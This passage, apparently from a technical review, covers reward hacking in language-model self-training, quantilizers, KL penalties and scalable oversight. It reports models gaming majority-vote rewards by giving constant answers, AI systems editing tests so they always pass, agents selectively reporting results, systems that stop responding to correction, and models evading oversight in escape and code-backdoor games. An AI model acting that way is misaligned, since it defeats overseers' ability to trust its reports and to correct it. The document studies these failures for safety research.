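By step 1,200, the model answered 1 to every question, along with some random text. Asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and answered 1, when the right answer is 8. The model trained on 16 problems per step and had passed its peak before it had seen every DAPO problem once. On MATH, it collapsed only after more than two passes through the problems. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that when problems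 are hard, learning to give consistent answers is easier for a model than learning to solve them.

A model's answers can collapse even while its reasoning stays sound. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority of its 16 attempts at each question. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. They published two of its attempts from step 846. In one, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both attempts earned the full reward because the model had also answered 0 in all its other attempts at those questions. It could evidently still solve the problems, but training had rewarded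 it for answering 0 instead.

In Rahman and colleagues' tests of majority voting, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pre-training, improved without collapsing. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. But when Zhang and colleagues trained the same Llama model by majority vote, its MATH-500 score rose from 47.0% to 51.0%, close to the 51.8% it reached when trained with correct answers. Repetition may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues went through their training problems once, whereas Rahman and colleagues used 1,024 problems in batches of 64, so a standard run of 496 steps covered each problem about 31 times.

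Agreement can also outrun accuracy without a collapse. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 questions and tracked the share of attempts that gave the winning answer. This share rose much faster than it did in training with correct answers, and soon reached its limit. Accuracy levelled off at around step 125. The researchers trained and tested the model on the same questions, a practice called test-time training, and got these scores:

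| Training reward | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.5% | 33.1% | 59.1% |
| Majority vote | 22.1% | 52.3% | 80.4% |
| Correct answers | 62.7% | 82.6% | 90.8% |

The bottom row overstates how much an answer key would help on new questions, because that model was trained on the answers to the questions it was tested on. The middle row shows a large improvement for a method that did not use an answer key.

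Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. With so few questions, the model can settle on a separate answer to each one, and learning stops once all its attempts agree. With a large supply of new questions, training keeps rewarding anything that produces agreement on questions the model hasn't seen, such as giving the same answer to every question.

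### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Training a model on its own majority vote can correct answers that the majority got wrong, which would be impossible if training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way for 20 steps, then tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost all of which were absent from its training data. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as random variation between samples would produce.

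Their explanation is that each update sums the contributions of a whole batch of questions, in this case 256. In batches of 64 to 128, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and the harm depends on whether many wrong labels push the model in the same direction. A hundred equal pushes add up to a hundred times the strength of one if they share a direction, but only about ten times if their directions are unrelated.

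To make this precise, let B be the number of questions in a batch and ε the share with a wrong majority. Let ρ_g be the average alignment between the correct contributions of two questions, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction, and let ρ_e be the average alignment between two errors. If errors and correct contributions are about the same size, then the part of the update that points away from the correct direction, relative to the correct update, has size R:

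R² = ε · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Suppose 30% of the votes are wrong and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, R is 0.48 with 16 questions and 0.22 with 256, and it approaches zero as the batch grows. If the errors are as well aligned as the correct contributions, R never falls below 0.3, however large the batch.

Wilson and colleagues measured these quantities on five models from the Qwen and Llama families. The errors from majority voting were about as unrelated as those from a random reward. After correcting for sampling noise, they could not distinguish the direction of the majority-vote update from that of an update based on correct answers. For 76 questions in one batch where the majority was wrong, they estimated that the update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

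They then flipped up to 30% of the correct labels at random, which left the direction of the update essentially unchanged. But when they flipped 20% by a shared rule, marking the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, the update's alignment with the correct direction fell to 0.29. With about 30% flipped by that rule, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly the wrong way.

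Majority voting should therefore work when its mistakes are specific to individual questions and the batch is large enough for them to cancel. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this required batches of well above about 50 questions. Wilson and colleagues expect the method to fail when many questions share a misconception, or when training repeats the same questions until their errors build up. Repetition fits Rahman and colleagues' runs, which made 31 passes. It doesn't fit the DAPO collapse, which began during the first pass. However, those batches had only 16 questions, so wrong votes may have cancelled less well.

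Collapse is itself a shared error, because once the answer 1 wins the vote on several questions, all those wrong labels push the model towards the same output. Wilson and colleagues may have stopped too early to see this. Their 20 steps covered 5,120 questions, while the DAPO run peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 questions, spread over many more updates. In Wilson and colleagues' run, the model's outputs also became much more random after step 15, and the share of answers that a program could read fell from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20.

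Even in this short run, training on correct answers worked better than training on votes. On MATH-500, the majority answer from 64 attempts was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training on votes and 84.5% after training on correct answers. The gap was much smaller for single attempts, where accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with correct answers. Training on votes had mainly taught the model to produce in one attempt what it could already find by voting, much like the sharpening that Huang and colleagues described.

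### Rewarding confidence

A model can also grade itself by how confident it is. The *self-certainty* reward is higher when the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. A model can raise this reward by becoming more certain of whatever it writes, even if its answers don't improve.

In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, rewarding a model for its own confidence led to collapse in every setting. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed after about 200 steps with this reward, although it stayed stable on mathematics with majority voting.

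One possible reason, according to Wilson and colleagues, is that a confidence reward favours the same kind of response on every question, so its errors add up instead of cancelling. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the alignment between this reward's update and the correct one was 0.90, or 0.97 after they controlled for answer length. With the same control, it was only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models. A separate learned reward model reached 0.98 on the Qwen model. The small error at 0.97 would look harmless in a single update, but may not be when repeated over hundreds of updates.

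### Keeping the right answer from disappearing

Training a model on a wrong majority answer makes the right answer rarer each time. If the right answer's probability falls to 5%, it will be missing from all 32 attempts 19% of the time. At 1%, it will be missing 72% of the time. When no attempt gives the right answer, the reward can't directly reinforce it.

A developer with some labelled questions can watch for this by checking how often at least one attempt is right. Wilson and colleagues checked after 10 steps, using 64 attempts at each of their hard problems. At least one attempt was right on 86.2% of the problems after training on votes and on 85.5% after training on correct answers. So, at least that early, right answers weren't disappearing any faster with votes.

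Labelled questions can also show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 170 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on their other test sets peaked at almost the same step, so stopping there preserved most of the gain. All of those tests were in mathematics, however, and a model trained on several subjects might peak at a different time in each.

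Another option is to collect all the votes from the original model before training and use them as fixed labels. The model then can't raise its reward by changing the labels. In Shafayat and colleagues' test, this prevented the collapse and gave similar accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced far less of the correct update. Both findings could hold if the model learns more slowly from fixed labels but can train on them for longer without collapsing.

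Shafayat and colleagues also tried training on only the easiest third of DAPO. They could choose these problems without an answer key by picking those where the original model's answers agreed most. The model went through them three times without collapsing, and scored about as well as one trained on correct answers to the full set. But its agreement reward reached about 0.9 very quickly, which left little to learn, and they warn that longer training might still cause a collapse.

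Yang and colleagues give less weight to questions on which the model gives very few different answers, and use a vote that takes the model's confidence into account. Together, the two changes raised the majority-vote scores to 23.5% on AIME 2024, 56.5% on AMC and 81.5% on MATH-500. These gains are modest, and the scores don't show how much came from the reduced weighting. That weighting also weakens learning when most of the model's answers are the same and correct.

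Zhang and colleagues base the reward on the reasoning as well as the answer. They collect the different answers the model gave to a question, then check which one the model finds most likely after each step of an attempt. The reward is higher if the attempt's final answer becomes the most likely one early and stays so. With this reward, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% on MATH-500, compared with 67.8% for majority voting and 67.6% for the best method that used correct answers, so the three were practically equal.

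This check should penalise an attempt that works out 68.4 grams and then answers 0, as long as another attempt still answers 68.4. If every attempt answers 0, the check has no alternative answer to compare, and it counts each attempt as perfectly consistent. The method might therefore slow a collapse, but it could not detect a complete one.

Rahman and colleagues instead changed the model before self-training began. They trained a Llama model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. Self-training with majority voting then improved its scores on new problems, but it did not when they left the reasoning out of the 43,500 problems. They had kept only reasoning that led to correct answers, so they still used ground truth, but before self-training.

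### Whether errors build up over repeated rounds

In the simplest case, repeating the process changes nothing. If a model learned to give its majority answer to a question every time, every later vote would return that same answer. A wrong answer would persist, but it would not cause errors on other questions. Errors can compound when training on some questions changes the model's answers to others, and those changed answers become labels in the next round of votes.

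Shafayat and colleagues' comparison on DAPO supports this account. They trained the same starting model in two ways, both using labels it had produced itself. The model collapsed when the labels changed as it trained but remained stable when they were fixed, so the feedback between the model and its labels seems to have done more damage than the wrong labels alone.

Wilson and colleagues measured how errors accumulated over nine consecutive steps. If the errors in different steps were unrelated, their total would grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps, or a power of 0.5. It grew slightly faster, with a power of 0.594, compared with 0.540 when they randomly reversed the direction of each step's error. The total of the correct updates grew with a power of 0.762. If those rates continued for 100 times as many steps, the accumulated error would grow about 15-fold and the correct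 signal about 33-fold, so training would keep improving the model. But nine steps are far too few to justify that forecast, and longer runs have collapsed, so such rates needn't last.

A consistent bias may be more likely to compound than a wrong answer to a particular question. In the label-flipping experiment, corrupting 10% of the labels at random had no measurable effect on the direction of the update, while corrupting about the same share according to answer length cut its alignment to 0.77. If a model's votes consistently favour short answers, they can push the model the same way on every question in every round.

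## Limiting how hard each round optimises

A grader with a consistent bias does less damage when each round selects less strongly. Several methods therefore assume an imperfect grader and limit the selection. Some have proofs, but these mostly cover a single round rather than the many rounds of a bootstrapping loop.

### Choosing at random from the top

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*. It ranks the options in a trusted distribution by estimated value and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), suggests using a distribution that gives each action the probability that a person would take it. With q = 1, the quantilizer then imitates that person, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

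Suppose a model can produce a million equally likely plans, one of which is catastrophic. If that plan has the highest score, a maximiser picks it every time. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks at random among the 10,000 highest-scoring plans, so the chance that it picks the catastrophic one is at most 1 in 10,000.

In general, picking from the top fraction q discards the other options and multiplies the probability of each remaining one by 1/q. No option can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If the trusted distribution is catastrophic with probability c, then:

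probability of catastrophe ≤ c / q

This holds for any errors in the value estimates, even heavy-tailed ones. The same reasoning applies to any hidden harm, so a quantilizer with q = 10% causes at most ten times the expected harm of sampling from the trusted distribution. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that obey such a limit.

In Gans's example with three answers, a rare bad answer has the highest reward. A quantilizer that keeps the top half of samples by reward (q = 50%) gives the bad answer 4% of the time instead of 2%, but raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.88, higher than best-of-n achieves with any n. With q = 10%, the bad answer appears 20% of the time and average quality is 0.80. With q = 2%, the quantilizer always gives the bad answer.

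A quantilizer with q = 1% can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely. A limit on KL divergence doesn't offer the same protection, because it restricts an average. In the earlier example of a heavy-tailed grader, the exploit became about 50 trillion times more likely with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

### What the guarantee assumes

Ryan Carey's *when to use quantilization* (2019) splits the true value of an action into U, the reward that somebody wrote down, and I, everything they left out. Suppose the omissions can only make things worse, and cost k on average in the trusted distribution. The quantilizer's expected true value is then at least the average of U among the options it keeps, minus k/q. With k = 1 and some invented rewards, the trade-off looks like this:

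| Fraction kept, q | Average written reward | Largest expected hidden loss, k/q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 50% | 60 | 2 | 58 |
| 10% | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| 1% | 75 | 100 | −25 |

Of these four settings, 10% has the best guarantee. If k were 15, plain imitation would have the best guarantee, at 35. Whoever sets q therefore needs a decent estimate of a loss that nobody wrote down.

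The guarantee no longer holds if the omitted effects can be very good as well as very bad. Ordinary decisions may have huge long-run consequences in both directions that roughly cancel on average. A quantilizer might keep most of the harmful ones and drop the beneficial ones, in which case only exact imitation is safe. Carey thought fully general, autonomous tasks probably had this problem, and that experiments should settle whether any important task meets the stricter assumption the guarantee needs.

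The method also needs a trusted distribution in which catastrophe is rare. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines performance as catastrophic if it falls below a certain threshold. That threshold lies between today's level and the much lower level that typically results from optimising a reward that contains no information about what people want. By that standard, optimising strongly for the wrong thing normally leads to catastrophe. Human behaviour is a plausible trusted distribution partly because nobody has optimised it that hard.

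Relying on human behaviour limits ability, though. If one human attempt in a million would solve a problem, a quantilizer with q = 1% solves it at most once in 10,000 tries on average. It can do about as well as a person on an unusually good day, which may be useful but isn't enough for a loop meant to go far beyond human ability.

### Many mild rounds amount to one harsh one

Suppose a sample from the trusted distribution is catastrophic with probability 10⁻⁶ and q is 10⁻². After one round, the risk is at most 10⁻⁴. If each later round uses the previous round's output as its trusted distribution, the upper bound rises to 10⁻² after the second round and to 1 after the third, at which point it no longer limits the risk.

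If the value estimates stay the same between rounds, taking the top 1% three times in a row leaves the top millionth, so three cautious rounds with q = 0.01 select exactly as hard as a single quantilizer with q = 10⁻⁶.

Best-of-n behaves the same way. Suppose a model learns perfectly to answer as the best of 100 samples would, and the developer then keeps the best of 100 answers from the new model. The result is equivalent to the best of 10,000 answers from the original model. With the heavy-tailed grader from the earlier example, three such rounds would leave average quality at 0.06 while the average score reached 81.

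One remedy is to fix the total amount of selection and divide it among the rounds. To keep the risk below 1% in this example, the fractions kept in each round must multiply to at least 1 in 10,000. That allows two rounds that each keep 1% of the options, ten that keep 40%, or a hundred that keep about 91%. Because the total selection is the same in each case, a long loop gains no more from selection than a short one if the value estimates stay fixed.

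These are worst-case figures. If catastrophic plans score no better than other plans, their share stays at one in a million no matter how many rounds are run. But a developer who could rule out high-scoring catastrophic plans wouldn't need a quantilizer.

Repetition within a single task causes a related problem. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a quantilizer chooses ten steps, each from the top 10% of options, no step becomes more than ten times as likely, but a particular sequence of ten can become ten billion times as likely. This does little harm if each step carries a separate risk, but it matters a lot if the danger comes from the combination, as in a malicious program where every line looks innocent.

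### Recursive quantilizers

Abram Demski, also a researcher at MIRI, wanted to apply quantilizers to the choice of the value function itself. *Learning Normativity* (2020) starts from the observation that nobody can write down a perfect *loss function*, the formula that training is meant to minimise. A developer might instead train a system to learn human values, but somebody must then define what counts as learning them correctly, and a mistake in that definition could reward the system for manipulating people. If the system is trained to learn how to learn values, somebody must still define what counts as doing that correctly.

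Demski thought each step up gained something, because people have useful but imperfect information to give at every level. He therefore wanted a design that learns at all levels and doesn't fully trust a single function at any of them. Children do something similar with language. They learn to tell correct usage from common errors, even though the sentences they hear contain mistakes, their teachers are sometimes wrong and the grammar rules have exceptions.

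A quantilizer seemed a good building block because it never relies fully on its value function. But people can't perfectly specify the value function or the trusted distribution that it needs. Demski proposed letting further quantilizers choose both.

The later version, in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), resembles Christiano's amplification and distillation. It selects whole question-answering systems. Besides ordinary questions, each system can say how to score other systems and which distribution of systems would be safe to choose from. The procedure runs as follows:

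1. People supply a scoring function and a trusted distribution of systems. A quantilizer uses them to produce a better distribution of systems.
2. Distillation produces a cheaper approximation of that distribution.
3. The procedure draws two systems from it independently, asks one for a scoring function and the other for a trusted distribution, and quantilizes again with their answers.
4. It distils the result, then repeats steps 3 and 4 until another round changes nothing.

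Demski had no firm proposal for q, which could stay fixed or come from a third system.

In Christiano's scheme, a person decides how to use the copies at every stage, which may limit how capable the whole system becomes. Recursive quantilizers could improve the method of reasoning itself. If people thought HCH, the tree of people consulting one another, was the right ideal, the quantilizers should end up approximating it.

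In this procedure, another system scores each system's output. The scorer came from a separate series of selections, so it might detect different mistakes. This should catch errors that arise by chance in sampling. But both systems come from the same human data and the same initial scoring function, so they can still miss the same mistakes, as copies of one model can.

Demski also wanted people to keep control without being taken too literally. If someone marks an answer as bad, the first selection removes systems that would give that answer. Later systems can interpret the same feedback based on what the person probably meant.

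The earlier version, in *Learning Normativity*, had a flaw that could hide errors. Malicious systems in the starting distribution could choose innocent-looking successors with subtle bugs. Feedback against the malicious systems would then do nothing, because the final distribution no longer contained them. The revised version also trains systems to recognise bad reasoning in one another's code, using examples that people have labelled, so people must understand the code well enough to label it.

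### When amplification outruns human input

Demski pictured training as a graph with human input on the horizontal axis and amplification on the vertical. A system with very little human input produces nonsense no matter how much it is amplified. A system with a moderate amount may fall apart or improve, but it also has a high risk of becoming capable and malign. Demski hoped that a system with enough human input would turn out well regardless of amplification.

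Since people can't supply everything at the start, a developer has to alternate between adding human input and amplifying the system. Amplifying too quickly is dangerous because the system interprets its own training data. A heavily amplified system that has learned too little may be sure that people are mistaken about something important and stop responding to correction, however much human input is added. Demski expected that developers would often restart early training from scratch with the new feedback included, but saw no easy way to tell when a system was about to stop responding to feedback.

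The hope depends on a *basin of attraction*, a set of starting points from which a process leads to the same kind of result. Inside the basin, each generation judges well enough to correct the random errors of the last. This works only if each generation is better than the one before.

By the end of the essay, Demski doubted that quantilizers were the right starting point, partly because they choose at random and partly because of the compounding risk. One poor scoring function can lead a quantilizer to select a bad system, which then supplies the scoring function or trusted distribution for further selections. A good trusted distribution can't make up for a bad scoring function, or vice versa, so nothing in the procedure corrects the error.

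Systems with wrong values may also be too common. Suppose one system in a million from the trusted distribution is capable and has the right values, while one in a thousand has equally coherent but wrong values. Selecting the good systems would require q to be about one in a million. The limit on risk, c/q, would then be 1,000, which is too high to rule anything out. The designers of the trusted distribution would have to make systems with wrong values much rarer relative to good ones before any selection began.

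### What an escape would have to prove

Demski suggested that if each round almost certainly improves both the scoring functions and the trusted distributions, later rounds should be better at recognising catastrophes. They could then select against dangers that earlier rounds could only hedge against.

Let cₙ be the chance that round n's trusted distribution produces a catastrophe. The total risk over all rounds is then at most:

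(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …) / q

If c₁ is 10⁻⁶, q is 10⁻² and cₙ halves every round, the total never exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁴, however long the loop runs. But in the worst case a round makes catastrophic options 100 times more common, so halving cₙ would require removing 199 out of every 200 of them before the next round.

Even a constant risk per round adds up. A risk of 10⁻⁴ per round comes to about 11% over the roughly 1,160 rounds of AlphaGo Zero's long run. A proof would therefore need to show that better judgement reduces catastrophes faster than selection concentrates them, and by a wide enough margin. Demski did not see how to argue this.

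A comment beneath *Recursive Quantilizers II* proposes drawing new systems only from close variants of the current one, so the quantilizer would need to find improvements rather than whole capable systems. It would also require each new system to beat all its predecessors and have, for example, half the estimated risk, and the process would stop if no candidate qualified. The sum above would then converge if the estimates were right. But earlier systems would supply the estimates, and the comment acknowledges that one bad estimate in the chain could cause a catastrophe.

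Another commenter, who reviewed the essay for the Alignment Newsletter, doubted that a method has to work at every level of ability. The reviewer preferred to notice when a method stops working, fix it and continue. For example, a system could revert to a safe default in any situation not on an approved list, and developers could lengthen the list over time. Demski replied that even a system slightly more able than any person could do great harm, and that every "it's probably fine" should come with a probability. The reviewer's approach seems more practical, but as the reviewer acknowledged, it assumes that the system won't prevent the repair.

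### KL penalties and moving references

No large developer is known to train its models with recursive quantilizers. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference model, normally the version that the training started from. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most implementations still used the penalty in 2026, while many alternatives had fallen out of use.

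A KL penalty relies on the grader being reliable near the reference model. It also slows learning, because the model has to move away from the reference to improve. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks graded by fixed rules, but warn that dropping it is riskier with a learned grader or a model as judge.

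If the reward has a ceiling, a KL penalty offers protection similar to a quantilizer's. Suppose rewards range from 0 to R and the penalty has strength β. The best trade-off follows the exponential formula from Gans's example, so no answer can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely as before. With R = 1 and β = 0.2, the limit is about 148. There is no such limit if the reward has no ceiling. Wang and colleagues describe several methods that cap rewards or flatten them at high values.

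The limit also depends on keeping the reference fixed. *Reference resets*, a recent technique, periodically replace the reference with the current model. If the reward stays the same and each period reaches its best trade-off, ten periods with β = 0.2 have the same effect as one with β = 0.02, which raises the limit from 148 to about 5 × 10²¹. A bootstrapping loop that measures each new model against the previous one has the same problem.

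Even so, Ackermann and colleagues found that resets improved results on a summarising task and led to models whose answers the grader judged more accurately. They attribute this to flatness, meaning that similar answers get similar rewards. On a sharp peak, the rewards for similar answers differ widely, for example when a judge accepts a wrong answer because of its formatting. If similar answers have similar true quality, at least one of those rewards must be wrong.

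Their own method looks for flat regions directly. The *gradient* shows how the average reward would change if training adjusted the model's weights, and the method subtracts a penalty proportional to its squared size:

average reward − γ · ‖gradient‖²

The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. Estimating the penalty's effect requires computing the gradient a second time at slightly shifted weights, so each update takes more computation. In one test, a small Qwen model solved school mathematics problems while a larger one judged its answers. Without the penalty, the gradient jumped as the model began to fool the judge, and true accuracy collapsed. With the penalty, accuracy kept improving. The method outperformed a KL penalty across the experiments, which also covered learned graders and fixed rules.

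The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions, which language models don't have. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the method could still settle in a flat region that is wrong. The model that learned to answer 1 to every question probably ended up in such a region, since its reward no longer varied. The method therefore seems useful against sharp exploits, but it sets no limit on risk that could carry over from round to round.

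### Knowing when to stop

A developer can also let the model optimise freely and stop before quality falls. This assumes that quality rises and then falls, and that the developer can detect the turning point. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four possibilities as selection gets stronger: quality may keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Stopping at the first decline is right if quality rises and then falls, but it misses the later improvement if quality falls and then rises.

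A developer can find the turning point by testing the model on held-out questions, as Shafayat and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues list several warning signs that need no answer key, such as outliers in the grader's internal representations, uncertainty estimated from the grader's last layer, and a rapid rise in a quantity called energy loss in the final layer of the model being trained. The jump in the gradient that Ackermann and colleagues saw might be another. Developers can only use such signs to detect failures similar to those researchers studied when developing them.

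Stopping early gives up whatever the model might still have learned. It also works poorly over several rounds, because if the first round stops at the peak, a second round with the same grader can only make the model worse. Reusing the held-out questions is also a problem, because a developer who picks the best of many checkpoints over many rounds will partly be selecting for lucky scores, which is regressional Goodhart again. With about 170 questions, as in Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO test, a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of almost four percentage points.

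### Softer choices among candidates

Restraints can also apply when a model draws several answers and chooses one. *Soft best-of-n* picks among the candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/τ). With τ = 1, an answer that scores 3 is chosen over one that scores 2 about 73% of the time, and a larger τ makes the choice more even. MBR-BoN takes the highest-scoring candidate after penalising answers that are far from what the reference model would normally write.

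Both methods assume that the model's ordinary answers are reasonably good, and both pass over some of the best answers, particularly unusual ones. Ordinary best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, so even without a penalty the risk in a single round is at most nc. But if the winners train the next model, this limit multiplies with each round. A penalty for unusual answers also weakens unless the developer keeps using the original model to judge what is unusual, because exploits that won earlier rounds have become normal answers for the newer model.

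*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes ways to balance the grader's score against closeness to the reference. Choosing the right balance still requires some information about true quality.

### Several graders, or one that distrusts the unfamiliar

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that gives each answer the average or the lowest of its members' scores. If it uses the lowest, a bad answer scores well only when every model overrates it. Suppose each of four models overrates 1% of bad answers. If their mistakes are independent, all four overrate only one bad answer in 100 million. If half of each model's mistakes are shared by all of them, all four overrate about one in 200, and adding more models with the same shared mistakes hardly helps.

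Aouad and colleagues cite a study by Eisenstein and colleagues, whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. This is to be expected when graders' errors overlap, as in Kohli's panel, where nine judges were worth about two. An ensemble also costs several times as much to train and run as a single grader, and taking the lowest score penalises good answers that any one grader underrates. Over repeated rounds, selection favours answers that all the graders overrate. These are rare at first but become common once the next model trains on them.

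A *pessimistic* reward model gives low scores to answers unlike those it was trained on. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), models trained against an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but models trained against a pessimistic reward model did not need the penalty. Pessimism should reduce ability less than a general limit on how far the model can move, because the model can still move any distance in directions that the reward model's training data covers well.

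Pessimism requires a way to recognise unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts a technique for making agents explore. One network learns to predict the outputs of another, fixed network on familiar data, and its predictions tend to be worse on anything new. Agents used these errors to find new things to explore, but the paper subtracts them from each answer's score in best-of-n. It proves that this beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified model, which it describes as an aid to intuition and not a realistic account of language models.

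A familiarity check that penalises everything unlike its training data will also penalise much of what a bootstrapping loop is meant to discover, such as a brilliant new proof. If the developer retrains the check on each round's winners, it will treat earlier exploits as familiar and stop penalising them.

More labels would make more answers familiar, but *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a lower limit on how many labels it takes to cover every kind of mistake, and the number is large. With 1,000 separate kinds of bad answer, 1,865 randomly drawn labels have a 95% chance of missing at least 12 kinds, even if every label goes to a bad answer. These gaps guarantee a minimum rate of bad answers after training. A new model may also make new kinds of mistake, so labelling would have to continue for as long as the loop does.

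## Keeping the evaluation ahead of what it evaluates

Gentler selection limits the damage a bad judge can do, but it doesn't improve the judge. A loop meant to improve its answers a lot also needs judging that improves as fast as the answers do.

### What outside checks leave unchecked

The best checks on a system are often external to it. Proof checkers, software tests and laboratory experiments don't share a model's blind spots, and persuasive writing doesn't change their results. They greatly reduce regressional Goodhart for whatever they check, because their measurements contain little error for selection to favour, but problems remain in what they don't check.

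A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what its author meant. Suppose a developer wants a provably correct sorting program and writes the requirement as "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list provably satisfies this, because the developer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Somebody still has to read the statement, which is usually much easier than reading the proof, but a full specification of a large program may itself be long.

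Tests cover only the cases somebody wrote, and a system with access to the test files may change them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) notes that in slightly misconfigured training environments, AI systems often edit the tests so they always pass. In some cases, systems that learned to do this also became dishonest in tasks unrelated to coding.

Checks on experiments and data can miss a different problem, selective reporting. Li and colleagues imagine that an AI agent doing a social science project could calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then write about the most surprising one. With 200 independent subgroups and no real effects, about ten results would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. Rerunning the code would confirm every number, because the problem is how the agent chose what to report.

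Outside checks also depend on people more than they seem to. Yang and colleagues point out that even rewards from running programs, formal proofs and games may depend on rules or reference answers that people wrote.

### Doing X and nothing else

In the MIRI exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky called a general form of this gap the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose a developer wants a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Running it on scrambled cubes shows whether it solves them and how many moves it takes, so training can reward correct solutions and fewer moves. But the program might also manipulate the computer's memory to emit mobile-phone signals and still pass every test of cube solving. Scoring whether the program solves the cube is easy, but scoring whether it does only that is very hard, because there is no end to the other things it might do.

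Yudkowsky thought this would put careful developers at a disadvantage. A team that doesn't worry about hidden extras can train on the simple score, while a careful team must first solve new problems. He guessed that such difficulties would together add about two years to a project.

An exact copy of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, but Christiano didn't expect exact copies. If people just can't tell a copy from the original, the copy could still have any extra aim they can't detect. Christiano therefore proposed a two-part solution.

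Christiano calls the first part *informed oversight*. A more capable overseer examines a weaker system's action and looks for signs that the system chose it for a harmful side effect. The overseer needs to see both the choice and how the system reached it. Having the system share weights with a second model that generates explanations might make this possible.

The second part deals with worst cases. An overseer that checks ordinary outputs may never encounter the one situation in which a system would act on a hidden aim. Christiano therefore wanted ways to find the situations in which a system is most likely to behave badly, to prove that it never will, or to understand its internals well enough to see why it won't.

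Both parts require an overseer more capable than the system it examines. Christiano hoped to get one by amplifying each trusted system before it oversees the next. He considered both problems hard, and the approach also assumes that amplification works.

### Amplifying the overseer along with the system

Overseer amplification is mainly a defence against extremal Goodhart, because an overseer that improves along with the system doesn't have to grade answers far beyond its own competence. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how well a chain of such overseers would work. They had language models play four games between a "Guard" that oversees and a "Houdini" that tries to get past it.

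They gave each model separate Elo ratings for its skill in the two roles. If G and H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini, then:

probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

They then compared these ratings with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes, as a rough measure of general ability. The last column of the table gives their estimate of how often a chain of overseers would succeed when the final system's general rating is 400 points above that of the first trusted overseer.

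| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group by discussion and voting | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | Both roles improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
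| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played crisis | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

A chain of oversight succeeds only if every step does. Adding steps makes each one easier by narrowing the gap between overseer and system, but it also adds chances to fail. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game. In the three games where Guards (the overseers) gained more from general ability than Houdinis (the systems they oversee), longer chains helped as the overall gap grew. When the Houdini had the advantage at equal general ability, a single step seemed best.

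*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites these results as showing that debate had the highest success rate of the four games. But debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance, since a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins.

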